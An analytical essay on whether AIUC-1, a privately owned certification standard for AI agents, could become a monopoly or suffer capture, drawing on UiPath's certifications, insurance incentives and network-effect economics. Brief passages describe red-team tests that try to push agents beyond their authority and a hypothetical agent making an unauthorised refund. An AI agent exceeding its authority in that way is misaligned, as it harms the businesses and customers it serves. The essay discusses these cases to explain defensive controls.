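# Could one company's licensed AI safety standard become a monopoly, and what guards against capture?

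## Who writes safety standards, who checks them, and the monopoly argument

A safety standard is a set of written requirements that someone can check a product, such as an electrical plug or a boiler, a process or an organisation against. Governments write some standards, committees of engineers and companies write many more, and private firms do much of the checking. Similar standards and checks for artificial intelligence have developed in about three years. An international committee published a standard for managing AI in December 2023. In 2025 a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. AIUC owns the standard, decides which auditors may apply it and issues the certificates. If enough buyers and insurers required such a certificate, one company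 could end up deciding what counts as safe AI and charging for certification.

How realistic that is depends on who holds which power, and the everyday words (standard, certified, accredited) cover some very different arrangements.

### The roles, and one product that passed through them

*Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary of certification terms from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a scheme as a set of rules covering what to check, against which requirements and by what method. The scheme owner develops and maintains those rules but need not have written the requirements, which can come from a law or somebody else's standard.

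An auditor collects evidence and compares it with the requirements. A certifier decides whether the evidence is sufficient and issues the certificate. One firm often does both jobs, but different firms can do them. An accreditation body checks whether certifiers are competent and impartial. A regulator makes or enforces law, and it can ignore certificates, accept them as evidence or require them. Certification in the strict sense comes from a third party that is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the product as a user, while a company's assurance about its own product is called a declaration.

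UiPath, a listed software company whose AI agents handle corporate work such as fraud detection, was certified twice in five months. In October, UiPath (2025) announced that the American audit firm Schellman had certified it to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. The following March, UiPath (2026) announced an AIUC-1 certificate for the agents themselves, after tests across more than 2,000 scenarios. Schellman was the auditor both times, but with different powers. For ISO/IEC 42001, it is accredited by ANAB, an American accreditation body, and decides whether to certify. For AIUC-1, it gathers audit evidence and writes reports, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate (Schellman, 2026).

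| Role | UiPath's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | UiPath's AIUC-1 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the requirements | A joint ISO and IEC committee | AIUC, with outside contributors |
| Tests how the agents behave | Outside the standard's scope | AIUC |
| Audits policies and controls | Schellman | Schellman |
| Issues the certificate | Schellman | AIUC |
| Vouches for the auditor | ANAB | AIUC |
| Regulator | No part | No part |

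The British Standards Institution (BSI) also works with both standards. Three accreditation bodies recognise it as a certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, while for AIUC-1 it audits operational controls.

An accreditation body can review a scheme as well as the firms that apply it. ANAB offers to review whether a scheme owner's programme is suitable. The review covers appeals and complaints, the impartiality of the owner's staff and the involvement of outside interests. AIUC-1's auditors, though, get their authority from AIUC.

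UiPath also helped shape the rules it later met. It became a "founding technical contributor" to AIUC-1 in November 2025 (UiPath, 2025), four months before it announced its certificate. The ISO/IEC dictionary distinguishes a participant, which works under a scheme's rules without shaping them, from a member, which helps to develop, revise or approve them. Companies also send experts to international standards committees, so UiPath's dual role proves little by itself. The risk of capture depends on whether anything limits the influence of a company that helps write the rules it is certified under.

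Neither certificate guarantees that UiPath's agents are safe. According to the dictionary, a statement of conformity does not in itself carry a legal guarantee. Anda Bologa similarly writes for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate confirms that a company has a process for finding and managing AI risks, but not that its chatbot will answer correctly.

### What a scheme owner can hold

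A scheme owner can hold four assets, each with its own legal protection: the text, the name, the test set and the right to authorise auditors.

Copyright protects a standard's text. The ISO/IEC dictionary, for instance, has a notice forbidding anyone to copy it or post it online without written permission. But copyright generally doesn't cover ideas, so a competitor may write a new document requiring the same safeguards.

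A competitor's standard will have to use a different name, because trademark law protects the original name and mark. The trademark owner decides who may advertise a product as certified under that name. If a customer's purchasing contract specifies the name, an equivalent certificate under another name may be worth nothing to the supplier.

The owner of a standard has a sound technical reason to keep the exact test attacks secret, because a developer who knows them in advance can tune a product to withstand those and little else. Secrecy also keeps rivals from running the same test and outsiders from judging whether it is any good. An owner can get part of the same effect by reserving the testing for itself. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, in July 2026, says that AIUC lists the requirements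 in a public registry and conducts the recurring technical evaluations itself.

Contract governs the right to authorise auditors. The accounting firm Sensiba obtained provisional permission to audit against AIUC-1 in the summer of 2026 and then audited Cresta, a customer-service AI company, while AIUC observed. Sensiba (2026) announced its full status that November and called AIUC "the accrediting body". That phrase is consistent with the ISO/IEC dictionary, which lists scheme owners among the possible sources of an accreditor's authority. But "authorisation" is clearer when the owner of a standard picks the firms that apply it, because the check is not independent of the owner. Even with full status, Sensiba cannot issue certificates. It tells prospective clients that its final report goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

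A standard's owner can publish the text for free and still control its commercial use and who may certify against it. ForHumanity, an American charity that writes audit criteria for AI systems, does roughly this. Its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) is under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone read and share it with attribution, but bars commercial use and altered versions. The manual also has a chapter on accrediting and licensing auditors. ForHumanity's *Authored work acceptable use standards* claim the audit process, the definitions, every audit line and the branding as the charity's property. A consultant can therefore study the criteria for free but needs permission to build a paid service on the text. A company that satisfies every audit line still has no recognised certificate until someone with the right to issue one agrees.

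A standard can therefore be free to read and still belong to a closed certification scheme. Publication is still useful because critics can find bad requirements and complain about them. But they cannot change those requirements, and a company that agrees with the critics cannot get the same certificate from anyone else.

### Where a standard comes from, and why people follow it

A private standard belongs to one company or closed group, which can change it. AIUC calls AIUC-1 a "private assurance standard". A consensus standard comes from a committee that works under published rules. In Circular A-119, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies to prefer consensus standards over standards that the government writes for its own use, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. The features OMB looks for include balance, a requirement meant largely to stop any single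 interest from dominating the decisions.

A standard qualifies as a consensus standard because of the procedures used to develop it, not because many people were consulted. Schellman says a consortium of more than 60 corporate security leaders developed AIUC-1, but AIUC still describes it as private. The distinction can affect antitrust liability. NSS Labs, a company that tested security software, brought an antitrust suit against the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose principal members included the antivirus maker Symantec. AMTSO and Symantec invoked a 2004 statute that exempts standards bodies from *per se* liability, the rule under which courts condemn conduct without weighing its benefits. As Contreras (2019) recounts, the US Justice Department opposed dismissal of the *per se* claims. The statute protects bodies whose procedures provide openness, balance of interests,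 due process, appeals and consensus, and whether AMTSO was such a body was a question of fact that its name did not settle.

Terminology varies. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) use "private standards" for all standards made outside government, including those made by consensus committees. They argue that such standards are the most promising practical way to govern AI, but they have in mind open processes with many kinds of participants, so their argument does not automatically extend to a standard with one owner.

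Standards also differ in why people follow them. People must meet a de facto standard because buyers, insurers or partners demand it, even though no law does. Mueller and Yoo give the example of CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running computations on its chips, which was at one point nearly indispensable for training advanced AI models although no committee had adopted it. People must meet a legal requirement because a legislature or regulator has imposed it, whatever the market prefers.

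European law has an arrangement in between. In July 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published their first standard designed to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Bologa notes that once the European Commission formally recognises it, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties. They may still prove compliance another way, though following the standard will often be easier.

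A standard's force does not depend on who controls it. Private and consensus standards can both become de facto standards, and a legislature can turn either into law by naming it in a statute instead of reprinting it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference.

### Market success, monopoly and capture

A standard succeeds in the market when many people choose it, but its owner has a standard-setting monopoly only when it can change the requirements or the price and those who need the certificate have no practical alternative. ISO/IEC 42001 has succeeded without creating such a monopoly. Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates, and Bologa calls the standard AI's first global trust mark. ISO and IEC own the text, but changing it takes a committee, and a company that dislikes one certifier's price can go to another. However, a law that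 named a single company's new scheme would give that company a monopoly before any customer had freely chosen it.

Having a monopoly is not in itself illegal in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *The Distinction Between Monopoly and Monopolization in Antitrust Law* uses "monopoly" to describe market control, whether lawful or not, and "monopolization" for the offence of combining that control with unfair conduct. The Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, explains that courts ask whether a firm won or kept its lead by improper means, which do not include a better product, superior management or historic accident. A scheme owner could therefore become the only practical source of a certificate without breaking antitrust law.

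Capture differs from monopoly in that it occurs when a body that writes or checks rules comes to serve the interests of those it should constrain, at the public's expense. The credit rating business was captured before the 2008 financial crisis even though several agencies competed. The companies that issued debt paid the agencies that rated it. Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that this arrangement, known as issuer-pays, contributed to inflated ratings, and he considers it the closest precedent for AIUC-1's incentives.

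A monopoly can also exist without capture. Nvidia came close to a monopoly with CUDA, but CUDA was a product and Nvidia had no duty to police anyone through it, so there was no regulator to capture. A sole certifier that kept its requirements strict, even when this annoyed the companies paying for certificates, would also be a monopolist that hadn't been captured, though it might still charge too much.

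### The argument in five premises

The argument that a licensed AI safety standard could become a harmful monopoly runs as follows.

1. One owner controls what certification requires. Others may advise, contribute text or carry out audits, but nobody outside the company can overrule it.
2. Early adoption makes that owner's standard the default. Auditors train on it and suppliers arrange their records around it, until switching costs more than a somewhat better standard would be worth. A believer in this premise would point to October 2026, when, as Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported, AIUC formed a partnership with the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2, an established form of audit report on software suppliers.
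3. Insurers, buyers or law make the certificate compulsory in practice. A supplier can live without a popular certificate. It cannot do so for long if its insurer refuses cover or its largest customers refuse to sign.
4. Competition, copyright and trademark law do not stop the owner from exploiting this position, whether by raising fees, shutting out rival auditors or rewriting the requirements to suit itself.
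5. The public is worse off than under the alternatives. The comparison has to be with arrangements that could really exist, such as competing certifiers, slow committees or a regulator short of expertise, each with costs of its own.

The first three premises together imply the monopoly. The fourth implies that the owner is free to abuse it, and the fifth that the result is a public problem as well as a commercial one. The argument needs every premise, so it is no stronger than the weakest. Some premises may support each other, though. For example, an insurer choosing which certificate to require will probably pick one that many suppliers already hold.

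Capture is not on the list, but it could make the fifth premise true if the owner relaxed its requirements to please the companies that pay for certificates. High fees could also make it true, as could an honest mistake in a test that everyone relied on. AIUC itself raised this last danger with the Financial Stability Board, warning that concentration in a few assurance providers or testing methods can lead to "correlated false confidence".

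## What one company controls: the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents

The first premise is that one owner decides what certification requires and nobody outside can overrule it. AIUC-1 is the clearest current test of this premise because its owner already sells certificates and has published the full requirements.

Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, used to work at Anthropic. He and his co-founders launched the company publicly in July 2025. Their other former employers include the consultancy McKinsey, the Center for AI Safety and the AI evaluator METR, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from Mindgard, a firm that sells AI security testing. AIUC raised $15 million in seed funding. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, provided $10 million of it through his investment firm, according to The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025). The smaller investors included Ben Mann,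 a co-founder of Anthropic, and former security chiefs at Google Cloud and MongoDB, according to Gallin's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15m seed round* (2025).

The round valued the company at about $57 million, according to *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a profile by the data vendor Preqin. At that valuation, the investors bought roughly a quarter of the company. Preqin gives its legal name as Caliber Labs, PBC. PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. That form doesn't give auditors, customers or the public a vote on the company's standard.

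Kvist presented the business as a middle way between regulation and self-regulation. He told Fortune (2025) that top-down regulation is "hard to get right" and that AI companies were already retreating from their voluntary safety commitments. His alternative was insurance, with AIUC tying the price and availability of cover to audit results so that a company with a safer agent would pay less.

### What AIUC-1 requires

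The 15 July 2026 release contains 51 active requirements in six domains. Most requirements are a single sentence. AIUC lists about 180 controls under these requirements, each a specific safeguard marked "should" or "may".

| Domain | Active requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Detect inputs written to manipulate the agent |
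| Safety | 12 | Test the system before deploying it |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from using its tools in unauthorised ways |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves each kind of system change |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use of the agent in cyberattacks |

AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board uses the example of an agent that tries to pay an unauthorised refund to show how the standard's requirements work together. Under the requirement on tool use, a company should limit its agent to approved functions, cap the rate and value of its transactions and log each call. The company may also require a person to approve sensitive payments. A separate requirement covers a test in which an outside assessor tries to get the agent to exceed its authority or reach restricted data.

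Most of the standard deals with commercial failures of this kind, such as leaked data, invented answers, offensive replies and payments that should not have been made. Only the two society requirements deal with large-scale misuse, one covering cyberattacks and the other chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. For each, the only "should" control is test results from the developer of the underlying model. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model can therefore rely largely on that developer's own report. If AIUC-1 became the only certificate that mattered, AIUC would decide what counts as a safe business agent, but it would have much less influence over the most dangerous capabilities of the underlying models.

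### From scoping to retest

In the first step, scoping, the applicant picks the agent it wants to certify, and AIUC's scoping method determines which requirements apply. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who has long written about compliance certificates, objects in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The applicant can therefore choose what counts as one, and which tools and data the audit covers. The July text supports his objection. AIUC proposed definitions of "AI agent" and "agentic system" to the Financial Stability Board, but the requirements it attached include neither definition. The applicant also writes its own list of risks, and one of the quarterly tests covers the high-risk outputs on that list.

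A narrow scope can mislead a buyer whose own set-up differs from the one AIUC tested. AIUC acknowledged this to the Board, saying that a vendor's certificate does not by itself show that a bank has configured the product properly.

AIUC then carries out an initial gap assessment, comparing the applicant's safeguards with the requirements, according to an article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop AIUC-1. So AIUC tells the applicant where it falls short and later decides whether it has fixed those shortfalls.

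According to Schellman, AIUC's technical tests come next, before the full audit. They consist of thousands of scenarios drawn from real failures. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs went through more than 5,000, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). Sensiba tells prospective clients that the applicant fixes the weaknesses found in testing before it is certified.

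Five of the requirements call for the applicant to appoint expert third parties to run tests at least every three months, and the controls under them add that it should keep records of the testers' independence. In practice, AIUC wrote these requirements and then supplied the testing itself, although the wording alone would let any qualified testing firm compete for the work. UiPath said that "third-party evaluators" had tested its agents. AIUC is a third party to UiPath, but it is not independent of the certificate that the tests support.

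The applicant chooses an audit firm from AIUC's list. The auditor reviews policies, production code, configuration and logs, and sends its report to AIUC. Zeltser worries about the influence of repeat business. Audit firms compete for clients, and he says promises of "fast and easy" audits have already damaged the credibility of SOC 2 reports. AIUC reviews the material before it issues a certificate, so it could catch a lenient audit, but it has its own reason to want more certificates.

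Roles also overlap at the audit software company Fieldguide (2026). Schellman audited Fieldguide's AI agents against AIUC-1, and auditors can use Fieldguide's platform to audit other companies against the standard. In Fieldguide's announcement, AIUC co-founder Dattani said that auditors could now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". Two months later, AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety.

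AIUC makes the final decision on certification. A certificate takes four to ten weeks to get and lasts 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry by Fin, which makes customer-service agents. The applicant pays for the audit and the testing. Mindgard says there is no list price and that the cost depends on the size of the deployment, the choice of auditor and the amount of repair work. Without a list price, outsiders would find it hard to notice if AIUC raised its charges once customers depended on it.

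AIUC retests the agent at least every three months. A failed retest puts the certificate at risk, but Mindgard found no published procedure for repairs or a grace period. A buyer can't tell from the certificate alone how long an agent might keep it after failing. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### Who can change the rules

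AIUC's public registry records the standard's requirements, along with which controls are mandatory, what evidence satisfies them and which requirements apply to which kinds of agent. AIUC could make certification much harder or easier by making an optional control mandatory, or the reverse, without rewording any requirement.

AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so a 12-month certificate spans about four revisions. The January 2026 update changed dozens of requirements and added a large group of controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard. Early that year AIUC also merged a requirement on approving system changes into one on accountability, and a requirement on transparency reports into one on documentation. Frequent revision helps because the products change quickly and a list of attacks goes out of date, but it also makes certified companies depend on AIUC's judgment several times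 a year.

Mindgard names Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase, UiPath and ElevenLabs as outside sources of technical advice on the standard. UiPath and ElevenLabs also hold certificates. The consortium of security leaders behind the standard grew from at least 60 members in February 2026, according to Schellman, to more than 250 by that summer, according to Sensiba. Neither Schellman nor Sensiba mentions members having a vote.

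AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board does not mention the consortium, and it sets out no procedure for voting on quarterly changes or appealing against them. It also includes no licence for the text and no rules on who may use the name AIUC-1. Members may still have influence, because AIUC is trying to sell certificates to large businesses and so has good reason to listen to their security chiefs, but it can decide against their advice.

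Anyone can read AIUC-1, and AIUC publishes a history of its changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but the evidence does not show that the standard is open source. Open source normally means more than public access. AIUC's own proposed definition of an open-source AI system requires terms that let people use, study, modify and redistribute it, and AIUC adds that releasing a model's trained parameters alone does not automatically qualify. By the same test, a published standard is open source only if its licence lets others adapt and reissue it. Mindgard quotes Mike Kim, who runs an AI governance consultancy, calling AIUC-1 "open source as a standard" while warning that the certifier and the insurer are the same entity.

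The first premise therefore holds for AIUC-1, as far as AIUC and its auditors have described the arrangement. AIUC controls the requirements, the tests, the list of auditors and the certificates, and the outsiders it consults have no visible power to block it. AIUC's submission came before the October partnership with the AICPA, which could in principle have changed this. But AIUC was still running the technical evaluations and authorising the auditors when Sensiba announced its full status in November. The premise would be false if a published charter gave the consortium or the AICPA a binding vote.

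Nonprofit ownership would not be enough to prevent one organization from controlling a standard. ForHumanity, a charity, says it relied heavily on volunteers around the world, who donated their time and their share of the intellectual property rights. It is now the sole owner of the audit criteria they helped write. A charity has no shareholders pressing it to sell more certificates, which removes one reason to weaken the criteria, but a volunteer who disagrees with a later change still has no obvious right to take the shared text elsewhere.

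AIUC also controls only its own scheme. IS Partners, a compliance firm, lists several other frameworks alongside AIUC-1, including one from HITRUST for managing AI risk in regulated industries such as healthcare. Schellman and Sensiba both offer HITRUST work as well as SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 audits. If AIUC withdrew its permission, either firm would lose only one line of business. That gives auditors some room to disagree with AIUC, though it doesn't help a supplier whose customer insists on an AIUC-1 certificate.

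### Whether insurance keeps AIUC strict

AIUC also sells insurance for the agents it certifies. This is Zeltser's most serious concern, because the same company writes the requirements, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. He reports that the security researcher Zack Korman sees conflicts of interest at every step. Mindgard summarises Korman's argument similarly and adds that it applies however AIUC has structured its insurance arm.

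AIUC has several conflicts of interest. It can create demand for its own testing by adding requirements to the standard. Passing an agent brings it closer to selling an insurance policy, and refusing a certificate risks losing a customer. None of this shows that AIUC has ever passed an agent that should have failed.

The founders reply that insurance creates the opposite incentive, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. According to The Star, Kvist also stressed the value of an outside judge, telling the magazine Inc. that investors look to Standard & Poor's, not Goldman Sachs, for an opinion on Goldman's bonds. Zeltser treats the credit rating industry as a warning. The strength of the founders' insurance argument against his concern depends on how much AIUC stands to lose.

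AIUC stands to lose much less than an ordinary insurer would. It is a coverholder at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, which means it can arrange policies on an insurer's behalf. The consultant Joerg Proeve identifies that insurer as Beazley in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. Mindgard describes the same division of risk, in which AIUC designs and prices the cover and keeps a commission on the premium, while the licensed insurer pays the claims. AIUC may also earn a further commission that depends on how the insurer's policies perform.

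An example with invented numbers shows how this affects AIUC's incentive. Suppose a company pays AIUC $50,000 for certification and then $100,000 for a policy. AIUC keeps $20,000 of the premium as commission and will receive another $10,000 if claims stay low. The agent then makes a mistake, and the insurer pays out $2 million. The insurer received $80,000 after commission, so it loses $1.92 million. AIUC misses its $10,000 bonus but keeps $70,000 before its own costs. The loss hurts AIUC, as the founders say it would, but AIUC still earns more than if it had turned the agent away.

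Repeated losses from AIUC's mistakes, however, could lead an insurer to cut the commission, demand tougher tests or stop backing the policies. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that an insurer with its own money at stake has reason to judge risk accurately, because it loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses the client if it charges too much. That reasoning applies well to Beazley, but it applies to AIUC mainly because AIUC needs Beazley, or a replacement, to keep carrying the risk.

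Proeve is more sceptical about combining the two roles. He argues that when the evaluator is also the insurer, its data is by definition not independent, and he makes the same criticism of Armilla AI, another coverholder that evaluates AI systems and offers cover. AI Frontiers would let the insurer assess the risk itself, because the insurer bears the cost of a bad assessment. The two views are compatible, since an insurer that pays for its own errors has a good reason to test carefully, even if other insurers shouldn't treat its results as neutral evidence. AIUC has less reason to test carefully than such an insurer, because others bear most of the cost of its errors.

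The discipline also applies only to insured agents, and a company can buy the certificate without the policy. ElevenLabs became the first to take the insurance in February 2026, and Proeve, writing later that year, still described it as AIUC's first public insurance customer. If an agent with a certificate but no AIUC policy causes a loss, AIUC's insurer receives no claim and no commission shrinks as a result. AIUC's reputation may suffer, but so might the reputation of a certifier that sells no insurance.

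Little money is at stake so far. Kvist predicted a $500 billion market for AI agent liability cover when he launched the company. A year later, Proeve called the total premium for dedicated AI liability insurance "immaterial". Proeve had also seen no public demonstration that test results predict how often an AI system causes losses or how large they are. Without that link, even a strict insurer might reward the wrong safeguards.

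Policy limits weaken the incentive further. AIUC's policies cover losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. An insurer has a financial reason to prevent a $5 million loss, but damage beyond the limit costs it nothing more under that policy. The founders' argument is therefore most persuasive for frequent, moderate, insured losses, such as mistaken payments, and least persuasive for rare disasters. It would be stronger if AIUC paid a fixed share of every claim itself, or if most certified agents carried its insurance.

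## How early adopters can make one standard the default

AIUC's control over AIUC-1 matters to the public only if companies come to need the certificate. The second premise describes one way this could happen, in which so many companies adopt the standard early that latecomers find it easier to follow them than to choose something better. In the 1980s, economists worked out when early choices have this effect, mostly with products such as telephones and computers in mind.

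### The adoption threshold

A product has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) includes both telephones, where each new subscriber is another person to call, and computers, where a popular machine attracts more software. A certificate works more like the computer. One certified seller gains nothing directly from another's certificate, but as more sellers get certified, buyers have more reason to learn what the certificate means and ask for it. Each buyer who asks then gives other sellers a reason to get certified.

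In Katz and Shapiro's model, a customer buys if

r + v(n) ≥ p

where r is what the product would be worth with no other users, n is the number of users the customer expects, v(n) is the value of a network that size, and p is the price. A certificate that no buyer recognises does little for sales, so a simple version for a seller of AI agents leaves out r. If each buyer who accepts the certificate is worth an extra b dollars to the seller, and the certificate costs c dollars, it pays when

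b × n ≥ c, or n ≥ c / b.

Suppose a certificate costs a seller $60,000 and brings in an extra $2,000 of business from each of its 100 possible buyers that accepts it. The seller breaks even if 30 buyers accept. A seller who expects 20 acceptances, worth $40,000, should decline, while one who expects 40, worth $80,000, should get certified. If most sellers expect 20, few get certified, buyers have little reason to ask for the certificate, and the low forecast comes true. If most expect 40, the high forecast can come true in the same way. The market tips when acceptance passes the break-even threshold and growth becomes self-sustaining.

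Because expectations matter, a standard's owner can gain by persuading people that the standard is already the default. Schellman's chief executive called AIUC-1 "the reference standard for AI agents" in February 2026, on the day her firm became its first authorised auditor.

Chance can also decide the winner. W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, imagined customers arriving in random order and choosing between two technologies. Some prefer A and others B, but each adoption makes the chosen technology more attractive to the next customer. In the certificate example, a seller who finds certificate B $20,000 better suited to its product will still choose A if A leads by more than 10 buyers, since each buyer in that lead is worth $2,000 to the seller. Beyond that point, both kinds of seller choose A and its lead keeps growing.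 A short run of early customers who happened to prefer A could create that lead, even if B would have served everyone better in the end.

An industry can sometimes escape an inferior standard. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that firms with identical preferences and complete information do not get stuck, because each knows the others will follow it to the better standard. Firms unsure of each other's preferences may all wait for somebody else to move. Communication can help, and AIUC's consortium of more than 250 security leaders gives large companies a place to compare views. But the consortium exists to develop AIUC-1, so it is better placed to coordinate a move to that standard than away from it.

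The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think this literature exaggerates the danger. They argue that ownership and contracts can solve many of the problems that others blame on network effects. For instance, an owner who expects to profit from a large network can give early users a discount to overcome their reluctance to go first. This is a good answer to the worry that a useful certificate might never catch on, but it is less reassuring about monopoly, since a single owner like AIUC has both the means and the motive to pay for early adoption and recover the money later.

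### What shared evidence changes

A seller that already holds one certificate may want a second, but only to reach buyers who do not accept the first. If the second also costs $60,000, the seller needs 30 such buyers to justify the expense. If reusing the policies, logs and test results from the first audit cuts the cost to $20,000, it needs 10.

| Buyers who accept only the second certificate | Extra sales value | Gain or loss at $60,000 | Gain or loss at $20,000 |
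|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $10,000 | −$50,000 | −$10,000 |
| 10 | $20,000 | −$40,000 | $0 |
| 20 | $40,000 | −$20,000 | +$20,000 |
| 30 | $60,000 | $0 | +$40,000 |

If sellers can't reuse evidence for a second certificate, a rival is shut out once more than 70 of the 100 buyers accept the first one. If they can, it takes more than 90. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) counts converters and multi-homing (using several systems at once) as one route to compatibility. Here, reusable evidence acts as a converter, and a seller with two certificates is multi-homing.

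Shared evidence makes a second certificate cheap to add, but a surviving rival protects the seller from the first standard's owner only if enough buyers will accept the rival's certificate instead. Suppose 70 buyers accept only the first certificate, the other 30 accept only the second, and the first owner raises its price to $100,000. The seller will still pay, because those 70 buyers are worth $140,000. Now suppose 60 of the 70 decide to accept either certificate. Dropping the first would save the seller $100,000 and lose it only the 10 buyers who still insist on that certificate, worth $20,000. The seller would come out $40,000 ahead even if the second certificate then cost the full $60,000 because there was no first audit to reuse.

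Companies can already reuse some evidence from one standard to meet another. Sensiba says that companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001 have a head start on AIUC-1 because the two overlap, particularly in governance and data security. Fieldguide built its AIUC-1 certification on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report. In both cases, reuse helps AIUC-1, the newcomer, win customers from established standards. A later rival would need companies to be able to reuse their AIUC-1 evidence just as easily. The technical test results would be the hardest to carry over, because AIUC designs and runs the tests.

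AIUC may also become less willing to support compatibility as it grows. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with small networks tend to favour compatibility, while firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to resist it, even when the public would gain. A contractual right to pass its complete test results to another certifier would give a customer some protection if AIUC became less cooperative.

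### Popularity and influence over the rules

Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in a survey of research on switching costs and network effects, use the term "early power" for the outsized influence of those who choose first. Some companies have this influence over AIUC-1 in two ways. They make the standard more popular by getting certified early and telling their customers, and they shape what later applicants must do by advising the standard's owner on the requirements.

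UiPath is one of these early adopters. It advised on AIUC-1 before its own audit, and its platform has more than 10,000 customers, according to TechIntelPro's *UiPath Becomes Founding Contributor to AIUC-1 Security Standard*. KPMG (2026) announced in August that it would join the consortium and that one of its agents had been certified. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said this could lead to "a broader assurance relationship". If KPMG also became an authorised auditor, it would hold a certificate, advise on the requirements and earn fees from checking other companies against them.

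Helping to make a standard popular is mostly harmless, since other companies can ignore the example. Influence over its content is riskier. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its competitors' costs by more. Unlike a firm that cuts prices to ruin a rival, it does not have to sell at a loss or drive competitors out of business. Their examples include mandatory product standards, which may cost a dominant firm almost nothing.

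Suppose a large seller with 100 contracts a year persuades a scheme owner to require a type of log that the seller's software already keeps. The change costs the seller $10,000 in paperwork, or $100 a contract. A smaller competitor with 20 contracts has to rebuild part of its product for $60,000, or $3,000 a contract, and raises its price by $1,000 to recover some of that. The large seller can then raise its price by nearly $1,000 without losing customers, gaining up to $900 a contract after the added cost. In general, the tactic is profitable when it raises the price a firm can charge by more than it raises the firm's average cost.

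A good safety requirement can also raise costs for small companies, so higher costs alone are weak evidence of capture. Logs, for example, help investigators work out why an agent made an unauthorised payment, and a small company that keeps none may well deserve to face higher costs. Stronger evidence would be that the adviser who proposed the requirement already met it, that the standard's owner refused a cheaper safeguard that worked as well in tests, and that failures did not fall afterwards while competitors raised prices or withdrew. The public history of changes to AIUC-1 gives their dates and wording, but to judge motive, an investigator would also need to know who proposed each change and what alternatives AIUC turned down.

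UiPath's and KPMG's double roles are not evidence that either has used the standard against competitors. The consortium may also limit this tactic, because security chiefs at large companies often buy AI agents and do not want to pay higher prices for unnecessary paperwork. But they also have a reason to favour strict requirements, since the seller pays for the audit.

### How SOC 2 became routine without a law

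AIUC-1's promoters present it as a "SOC 2 for AI agents", as Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines whether a supplier has adequate controls over its information systems. No general law requires American software companies to have one, but those that sell to large businesses can expect to be asked for it.

The practice grew out of payroll and similar outsourced work. In 1992 the AICPA issued an auditing standard, SAS 70, under which a payroll company's auditor could write one report for the auditors of all its clients. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 indirectly increased demand for such reports. It required companies listed in the United States to report on their controls over financial reporting, and many of them needed evidence about the firms that processed their transactions. Customers also began to treat SAS 70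 reports as proof of good security, although the AICPA had designed them for financial audits. In 2011 the AICPA introduced SOC 2 for that purpose. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the supplier can add privacy, confidentiality and a few other subjects.

Cloud software then made SOC 2 reports widespread. A company that had once installed programs on its own machines now sent its data to dozens of suppliers, and its security staff had to question each of them. A supplier could answer many of those questions by showing every customer the same SOC 2 report. As more purchasing departments added the report to their standard forms, n rose for every supplier. Start-ups such as Vanta, founded in 2018, then sold software that collected much of the evidence automatically, which reduced c. Both changes made it easier for the next supplier to justify getting a report.

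SOC 2 therefore supports the second premise, that voluntary adoption can make a private organisation's standard nearly unavoidable. But the AICPA does not test suppliers or issue SOC 2 reports. Licensed accounting firms compete to do both, as *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) makes clear in describing the criteria they use. A supplier that dislikes one firm's price can hire another, whereas with AIUC-1 only the audit is open to competition.

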